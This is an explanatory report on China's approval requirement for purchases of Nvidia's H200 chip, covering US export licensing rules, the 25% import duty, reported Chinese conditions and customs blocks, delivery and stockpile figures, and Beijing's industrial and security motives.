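# Beijing's approval requirement for purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip

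## The H200 chip and the American permission to sell it

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia designs for building and running AI models. A Chinese company that wants to import it needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments, and Chinese permission has been harder to get. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Chinese authorities had by November 2026 withheld approval for large-scale imports of chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell.

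The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, issues the US licence that allows an exporter to send a controlled chip to a named customer. Beijing's approval is a separate decision by Chinese authorities to let a Chinese company buy or import the chips, and neither permission implies the other.

### What the chip can do

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice as much as the H100, an earlier Hopper chip. It lists the H200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor, as 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times the H100's.

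Both numbers matter for AI work. Training, the computation that produces a model, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Inference, the computation that runs a finished model for its users, is often limited by memory speed instead, because the chip has to reread the model from memory for each piece of an answer. Faster memory therefore gives faster answers even where the arithmetic units are no better. Two later Nvidia generations, Blackwell and Rubin, are more advanced than Hopper.

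American export rules grade chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable, since a processor can usually do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The formal BIS definition counts "multiply-accumulate" steps and doubles them, because each contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets already count the two separately, so their figures need no doubling.

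There is a trap in the published figures. Nvidia gives the main version of the H200 a speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but a footnote in the data sheet, visible in AceCloud's *Nvidia H200 GPU Datasheet* (2026), adds the words "With sparsity". The number assumes that half the values in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip. BIS counts ordinary, dense calculation, where the speed is half as high:

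H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H20 is the weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed to fit earlier American limits for China. Its commonly reported dense speed is 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H200 has about 6.7 times the processing performance of the H20, a measure that covers only arithmetic. The H20's memory bandwidth, usually given as about 4 terabytes per second, is not far below the H200's, so the H200's advantage is much larger for training than for many kinds of inference.

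### From prohibition to case-by-case review

The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and tightened them a year later, setting a main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Nvidia used the H20 to stay under it, but in April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence as well.

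President Donald Trump changed direction on 8 December 2025, saying in a social media post that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He said he had told the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who had "responded positively". *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) reported that the permission excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips, and that the Commerce Department was still working out terms for other chipmakers such as AMD and Intel. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) described the required payment as a 25% surcharge; Trump's wording, reproduced by ArcaMax, was that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

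BIS's new rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026, five weeks after the post. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications for chips of this class under a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse unless given strong reason not to. The rule introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP of less than 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. Using its "with sparsity" speed would give a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly suggest that it is ineligible, but the H200 is listed in the rule as an example of a chip that qualifies. AMD's MI325X, a rival chip, also qualifies.

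Falling below the ceilings is only the start. The chip must already be on commercial sale in the United States, and the exporter has to certify or document the following:

- American customers come first. Exports to China must not delay any existing or new US order for the exporter's advanced chips, and must not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
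- Exports of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use at home, counted from the chip's first commercial shipment there to the date of the application.
- An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in any party to the deal. It may test a sample that it chooses itself.
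- The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or serve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Nor may such users reach the chips remotely.
- The Chinese customer must have procedures for screening its own users, and the exporter must describe these to BIS together with the physical security of the site.
- If outsiders will rent computing time on the chips, the exporter must list any who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
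- A customer that rents out computing may not hand over the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to any user whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter must also report the chip's specifications and explain any change since its launch, which makes it harder to export an improved version under an old name.

The volume limit is set at half of sales in the United States rather than at a fixed number, so it rises with every further sale there. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to all its Chinese customers together. The rule's introduction counts chips, while its binding text counts their combined TPP, but the two methods give the same answer for a single model.

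Some in Congress expected the supply condition to be more restrictive. In Bloomberg's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), John Moolenaar, the leading Republican on the House China committee, argued that a memory chip shortage would limit the number of licences because exporters could not truthfully certify that American buyers would go unharmed. The volumes BIS later approved suggest that the condition was not a major obstacle, at least through May.

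An exporter that meets every requirement on the list is entitled to a review, but BIS can still refuse the application. If the exporter omits the certification, the presumption of denial applies instead.

### Why the chips pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the American rule closes the direct route from there to China. The rule's easier review covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country remain under the presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The laboratory test must also take place in the United States, so the chips have to be shipped there and pass the test before going to China.

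The detour through the United States allows the government to collect the 25% charge. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which placed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the country. Its legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the charge on sales to China was imposed as a tax on imports from Taiwan.

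The duty affects almost only exporters because it exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and public agencies. It also applies to a narrow range of chips. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, one set of covered chips has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both ranges, and Clifford (2026) lists the tariff as part of the Nvidia deal in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*.

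Under the proclamation, importers cannot claim drawback, the refund of duty normally available on goods that are later sent abroad. They owe the duty when the chip enters the United States. An importer would pay $5,000 on a chip with a declared value of $20,000, and would not get it back if Chinese officials later turned the chip away.

### Who received US licences

Approvals came slowly at first and then in bulk. In late February, a Commerce Department official told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

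By 14 May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, citing a Reuters report based on three people briefed on the licences, named four of them: the e-commerce groups Alibaba and JD.com, the games and messaging company Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Each could receive up to 75,000 chips under its licence. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* added that Lenovo and Foxconn held licences as distributors. In July Reuters reported further approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips, and Shepardson and Freifeld identified a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE as one of the recipients.

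Firmer evidence arrived on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. BIS had approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is roughly one chip in four. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) broke down many of the approvals by supplier, and the two accounts together name these buyers:

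| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none named |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none named |
| BYD | 4,000 | none named |
| DiDi | none named | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none named | 75,000 |

These come to 572,000 chips, so about 307,000 went to buyers not named in either account. The headline total includes at least 300,000 AMD chips, so approvals for Nvidia chips in the period came to no more than about 579,000.

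In August, a press article by James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported a higher allowance of up to 100,000 chips per company. Both figures may be right, since BIS continued approving sales after the released tables were drawn up, but licence records so far support only the 75,000 figure.

The records also caused concern in Washington because Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies allegedly backed by the military. Their 272,000 chips make up 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. The department replied that its rule imposes significant extra requirements on applicants. Both statements can be true, because the rule bans military users as defined in the export regulations,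 and being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself trigger the ban.

The tables bear the date 11 May 2026. Against the approved sales they carry the status "Approved, not shipped".

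## How a Chinese company asks Beijing for approval, and what happened to the orders

The first report of Beijing's approval requirement appeared on 9 December 2025, the day after Trump's post. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that Chinese regulators were discussing how to allow limited access to the H200. Buyers would probably have to submit a request and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. Firstpost's *China to keep an eye on what Nvidia sells* (2025) listed other measures from the same report, including more customs checks on imported chips, energy subsidies for data centres that use Chinese chips, and a possible ban on public-sector purchases of the H200.

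All of this was provisional. Benzinga (2025) reported that regulators had not made a final decision, and Chakravarty, summarising the report for Reuters, described the talks as ongoing. Semafor's *China to allow limited imports of advanced Nvidia chip* (2025) treated the approval process as a possibility. Some coverage overstated the evidence. Firstpost's article, for example, opened by stating that China "has set a limit" on H200 imports.

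### A requirement without a published rule

No regulation, official notice or application form for H200 purchases has come to light. Chen and Gorin report in *China May Curb Nvidia Chip Imports Despite US Ban Being Lifted* that China's foreign ministry offered no details in December. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) lead the country's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Neither answered Reuters' questions in January 2026 or in November. Almost everything known about the procedure therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

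This leaves a Chinese company in a weak position, with no public criteria to write its request against, no known deadline for an answer and no known way to appeal. An American exporter, by contrast, can read BIS's conditions and judge whether it meets them. The scope of Beijing's instructions can also be unclear. When officials warned companies against buying the H200 in January, Reuters could not establish whether the warning covered existing orders or only new ones.

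Chinese officials had already used direct instructions to stop chip purchases. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report covered in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

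### The request and the decision

On 8 July 2026, The Information reported that companies had to tell officials how many H200s they needed and why. According to the December account, they also had to explain why Chinese chips would not do. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s.

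Nobody has reported what evidence officials accept for the third part. Companies that want to train large models probably have the easiest case, because the H200 is considered far more efficient at this than Chinese processors such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. In January officials had told companies to buy the chips only when "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions limits purchases to special cases* (2026) pointed out that they left the word undefined, which gave them room to relax the policy later. The only example reported at the time was research and development with universities.

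Accounts of who approves purchases have changed. In late January, Reuters' *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* cited two people who said the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by four companies. One of the two said the NDRC was still working out the conditions. By August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that every purchase needed case-by-case approval from the NDRC. Both accounts could be true if the ministries approve a buyer in principle and the NDRC then rules on each order, but no official has described this division of work. The industry ministry's role since January is unclear.

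### The conditions

The conditions reported in 2026 limit what the chips are for, how many a company can have and where it can put them.

According to the July report in The Information, officials would allow limited purchases for training models and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. This preference for Chinese processors would be hard to enforce, since a company can use software to switch an H200 between training and inference. No account mentions any inspection of how buyers use the chips.

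In August, the Financial Times reported that Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, and that regulators had told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. But Tom's Hardware reported that the city lacks the electricity to run so many chips. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need as much as 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

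Early reports mentioned two other conditions that remain unconfirmed. Officials discussed making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200 purchase, but no later report shows that they adopted the idea. The other condition was a ban on public-sector buyers. A university procurement result of 21 October 2026 lists two H200 cards, which suggests that any such ban has exceptions.

### The January block at customs

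Even with approval to buy, a company can't get the chips if customs officers turn them away. In January 2026, the signals from Beijing changed almost weekly. On 8 January, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed the first instruction. The same day, Bloomberg reported that China expected to approve some imports as early as that quarter.

Officials took a harder line the following week, summoning technology companies to meetings on 13 January and telling them not to buy H200s unless necessary. Customs authorities told customs agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to three people cited in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted sources say*. One of them called the officials' wording "basically a ban for now". The authorities gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was formal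 or temporary. BIS's rule allowing case-by-case review took effect that week.

The customs report is the best supported of the January claims because another report described the block's effects. On 16 January the Financial Times reported that makers of H200 parts had paused production after the block. Reuters could not immediately verify that report. It added that the suppliers had been working around the clock so that Nvidia could begin shipping as early as March.

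Twelve days later the policy seemed to reverse. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* cited four people as saying that the three companies had received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and that other companies were queuing for later rounds. DeepSeek's approval followed on 30 January. All four approvals came with conditions that officials had yet to settle. A fifth person said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not turning the approvals into purchase orders. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that the company had not heard about the first three approvals and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

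The caution proved justified in May, when Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the H200 had still earned the company nothing in China and that Nvidia did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports. A buyer can do little with an approval whose conditions are unsettled, and in those months it brought Nvidia no more revenue than a refusal would have.

### The first deliveries

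The first official confirmation that chips had shipped came from Washington on 14 July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place" and called the quantity "trivial". Quaggin (2026) noted in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that the US was licensing a broader group of buyers while deliveries stayed negligible.

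Larger batches arrived over the next few weeks. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, two people told the Financial Times for a report of 18 August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments. Each delivery was about a tenth of 100,000 chips, the higher of the reported US allowances per company. James said the shipments arrived under case-by-case import licences, which matches the account of the NDRC ruling on each purchase.

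By early November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, though this rests on one person's account.

### Stalled orders and rising prices

As far as the press has been able to find out, a buyer whose order is blocked is usually left waiting for an answer rather than formally refused. Meanwhile, the American licence goes unused, and someone has to bear the cost of chips that are already made.

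Accounts differ on whether Nvidia or its Chinese buyers bear the risk that China will refuse import approval. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Nvidia wanted payment in advance because approval was uncertain. That would have put buyers' money at risk. Nvidia denied requiring advance payment, and All About Industries' *Nvidia As A Pawn in the Chip Dispute H200 in China* quotes a spokesperson as saying "We do not require upfront payment". If so, Nvidia bears more of the risk, along with the non-refundable 25% import duty.

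Meanwhile the unsold stock grew. In August Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. Three months later about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The chips were scarce on the mainland. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. One said that by the end of October sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, when Washington still banned H200 sales to China. American permission had not made the chip cheaper for mainland buyers, although soaring demand for AI computing would have pushed prices up anyway.

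EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes the 6 million yuan as a quote and says nobody has confirmed a sale at that price. The quote works out at 750,000 yuan per chip, but a server also contains processors, memory and networking equipment. The university procurement result gives a firmer figure of 437,350 yuan for each of its two cards. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $66,000, more than double the approximately $27,000 that Chinese companies expected to pay when they ordered in 2025.

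Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American limits.

### Counting the chips

The table sets out the main reported quantities. Only the American licensing figure comes from official records.

| Stage | Number of H200s | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders | more than 2 million | December 2025 | Unnamed sources, in The Standard |
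| US licences | no more than about 579,000 Nvidia chips | December 2025 to May 2026 | US licensing records |
| Beijing's conditional approvals | more than 400,000 | 28 January 2026 | Unnamed sources, in The Standard |
| Total under consideration in Beijing | possibly under 200,000 | 8 July 2026 | The Information, in The Straits Times |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | about 10,000 each | 18 August 2026 | Financial Times, in Reuters |
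| Deliveries to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each | 6 November 2026 | One unnamed source, in AsiaOne |
| Stock in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | 6 November 2026 | Two unnamed sources, in AsiaOne |

These rows do not track a single batch of chips, so the differences between them are not meaningful. The two delivery rows may overlap, since ByteDance and Tencent could be among the "several" companies. The order figure is also uncertain. The Financial Times reported in January that Nvidia had expected more than 1 million orders from China, which is consistent with 2 million but could equally reflect a stricter definition of an order.

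The reports do not connect the January figure of more than 400,000 chips with the July figure of possibly fewer than 200,000. Officials may have cut the January approvals when they settled the conditions, or the July figure may cover a new round.

American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips going there need a US licence. The Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is slightly larger than the maximum that BIS had approved for Nvidia by May, though the further approvals reported in July could cover the difference. If Kessler was right that shipments to Hong Kong were trivial in mid-July, nearly all of the stock must have arrived in the following four months.

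### What Nvidia's sales figures imply

Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the anonymous reports. In August, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next quarter. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Kress disclosed the sales on 17 November, when she announced that such shipments had stopped.

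The best available price is the $27,000 a chip that Reuters' sources gave for the Chinese orders of late 2025. At that price:

$2,400,000,000 ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

Reported mainland deliveries are below 89,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent together account for about 20,000. Five companies with 10,000 each would have 50,000, and it would take nine to reach 89,000. Nine is more than "several" usually suggests, although Washington had cleared about ten buyers by May.

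Deliveries to the mainland may have been larger than reporters knew. Or some of the revenue may have come from chips that Chinese customers bought and kept in Hong Kong, as regulators had told them they could. Nvidia's annual reports have grouped Hong Kong with mainland China in regional sales figures, so Kress's "China" may include both.

The price could also be wrong. If Nvidia added the 25% duty to its price, each chip would cost $33,750 and the total would fall to about 71,000 chips. "Licensed Hopper data centre products" could also include networking equipment or complete systems, which would mean fewer chips for the same money. It could include the weaker H20 as well.

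At $27,000 each, the estimated 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods. Unless the estimate is badly wrong, Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of these chips, even if Chinese companies had ordered them.

Chinese business news outlet Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) confirms the $2.4 billion, but neither it nor AsiaOne divides the sum by product, customer or destination. The number of H200s that reached the mainland by November is therefore unknown. The anonymous reports suggest some tens of thousands, and Nvidia's revenue could include more.

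## What Beijing weighs when it decides

Chinese officials have never publicly explained why so few H200s enter the country, or confirmed that they restrict the chip. In July 2026, when reports said that some purchases would go ahead, the Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang said only that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent. According to The Straits Times, Liu added that China opposes the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation of technological and economic issues". The foreign ministry had been no more specific the previous December.

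Outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from anonymous accounts, the purchases that officials allow and the state of China's chip industry. Refusing a request to buy H200s keeps a customer for Chinese chipmakers and limits reliance on an American supplier whose hardware Beijing says it distrusts. Approving it gives a Chinese AI company computing power for training that no domestic supplier can match.

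### A home market for Chinese chips

The Straits Times attributed the import delays partly to a fear that large numbers of American-designed processors would hold back the domestic industry. A chipmaker has to pay for a new design and reserve factory capacity long before it sells the first chip, and it can do so more easily when its customers have few alternatives.

Customers also help a chipmaker improve its chips and software. Developers use a chip through a layer of software, called CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, attributes much of Nvidia's software advantage to its users, because leading AI companies push the chips hard and expose slow points, which Nvidia then fixes in its software and its next design. Chinese AI companies could do the same for Huawei, but Epoch AI says this process is still at an early stage and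 that Chinese labs "still reach for Nvidia hardware when they can get it".

The quantities make the fear credible. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together, the 2026 chips would match the arithmetic power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or of the same number of H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. The 2 million H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered would have supplied more than twice as much arithmetic power as Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong amount to about two thirds of that output, and the reported July ceiling of 200,000 to less than a quarter.

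Restricting imports also changes which chip is the better buy. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, a Huawei chip due in late 2026. At the $27,000 Chinese buyers expected to pay in 2025, an H200 offers nearly 50% more arithmetic per dollar than the Ascend, but at the roughly $66,000 a card in the October university purchase, it offers about 40% less.

Domestic suppliers have been gaining ground. According to the market research company IDC, whose figures appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia was only narrowly ahead of Huawei in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives more of IDC's data:

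| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (owned by Alibaba) | 7% | not given |
| Cambricon | 5% | not given |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip business) | 4% | not given |
| Hygon | 3% | not given |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more. IDC counted chips, not computing power, and did not say which Nvidia products it included. Hardly any licensed H200s had shipped by then, so they can account for almost none of Nvidia's total. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips is effectively zero, so he and IDC are presumably counting different things.

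It is also hard to say how much of the shift Beijing caused. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists Beijing's import approvals and promotion of local chips alongside Washington's restrictions.

### Dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off

Reuters' November account, carried by AsiaOne, attributed Beijing's limits on the H200 to concern about dependence on American technology. TSMC manufactured Huawei's first Ascend 910 chips until 2020, when the Trump administration blocked the arrangement. Washington also surprised Nvidia's customers in April 2025 by imposing a licence requirement on the H20. BIS could tighten the H200 rule in the same way.

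Chips that are already installed keep working after a ban, but the buyer loses future orders and perhaps repairs and support. The deeper dependence is on software, because engineers who have spent years writing for Nvidia's CUDA would have to redo much of that work to switch to Huawei's CANN. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting, and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases of the H20.

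### The security dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and to submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and said that unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

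Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips have no kill switches either, and argued that building one in would help hackers.

The regulator published no test results and identified no suspect component or code. The American tracking bill proposed what chips should contain in future, so it is not evidence of what the H20 contained. Nvidia's denial is also hard to check, because outsiders cannot fully inspect such a complex chip.

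There is even less evidence of a security risk for the H200. The Straits Times says that Beijing has cited a cybersecurity risk without giving details. A suspicious official could point to the American rule that sends every shipment through a US laboratory first. But security is unlikely to have been the deciding factor, because officials reportedly allow companies to use H200s for training, where a backdoor could expose their most valuable models. Security concerns would better explain the ban on public-sector purchases that officials were reportedly considering in December.

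### The shortage of computing power for training

The main argument for granting requests is that Chinese AI companies cannot get enough computing power at home. Two people told The Information that soaring demand had helped persuade the authorities to allow some H200s. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-controls lawyer, similarly said that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. The gap is widest in training, although *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese suppliers above half of the overall market by July.

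The table compares the H200 with the three Ascend chips that Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. The figures for the 950 series come from Epoch AI. The 910C's arithmetic figure comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues against selling H200s to China.

| Chip | Arithmetic power relative to the H200 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
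| Nvidia H200 | 100% | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | about 80% | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 50% | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 50% | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

Huawei's older 910C comes closest to the H200 in arithmetic on paper, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. Software probably explains part of the difference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In Huawei's published plans, the first chip to beat the H200 on both arithmetic and bandwidth is the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027.

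The newer 950 is weaker than the 910C because of how Huawei has to make it. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating). For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei also cut each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Defects fall more or less evenly across a silicon wafer, so a smaller die is more likely to have none.

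Memory is a tighter limit on output. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which manufacturers stack memory dies and place them next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 get their memory from these sources:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower type of memory that China can make in quantity.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
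- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six therefore has Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, not much more than its total for 2026.

Forecasters have disagreed about how serious the manufacturing problem is. In its 2025 forecast *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, with capacity for advanced chips growing from 45,000 wafers a month to 60,000 in 2026. McGuire was more pessimistic, and his central case was that Huawei would make 1 million chips in 2026. IDC's count of 572,000 in six months is ahead of that pace, and is consistent with Epoch AI's 1.5 million if Huawei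 speeds up in the second half of the year.

### Training on Nvidia, inference on Chinese chips

Beijing's reported compromise is to allow some H200s for training and steer inference to Chinese processors. This uses each kind of chip for the work it suits best. In a large training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results for weeks, so weak chips or unreliable software slow down the whole job. Inference is easier to divide because a company can send different users' questions to separate groups of chips.

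Huawei designed the 950 series with inference in mind. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer. At Epoch AI's assumed price, the 950DT offers slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar than a $27,000 H200, so a company that moves inference to Huawei may give up little.

Inference is also steadier business, since a popular service needs chips for as long as people use it. Reserving inference for Chinese suppliers gives them revenue and users without making AI developers train their best models on inferior equipment. Analysts told Feng that the July easing was a "middle-ground solution" that would "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up.

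The compromise does less to reduce dependence on Nvidia. Developers who train on H200s continue to write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and training is the task for which Chinese software most needs demanding users. If the exception lasts for years, it could prolong China's need for imported chips.

### The orders for a weaker Nvidia card

The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for professional computers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least 3 million of them by October 2026, at a price of about $11,400 each according to two of Reuters' sources in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million. Tansun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, publicly disclosed a purchase of 20,000 cards, according to 권 (2026) in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*.

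These orders are awkward for the idea that Beijing is protecting its chipmakers. The three companies want the cards mainly for inference, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, and inference is the work that officials reportedly want Chinese chips to do. The quantity is large as well. If the card stays below the American threshold of 4,800 in total processing performance, the most arithmetic that 3 million of them could add is:

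3,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 910,000 H200s

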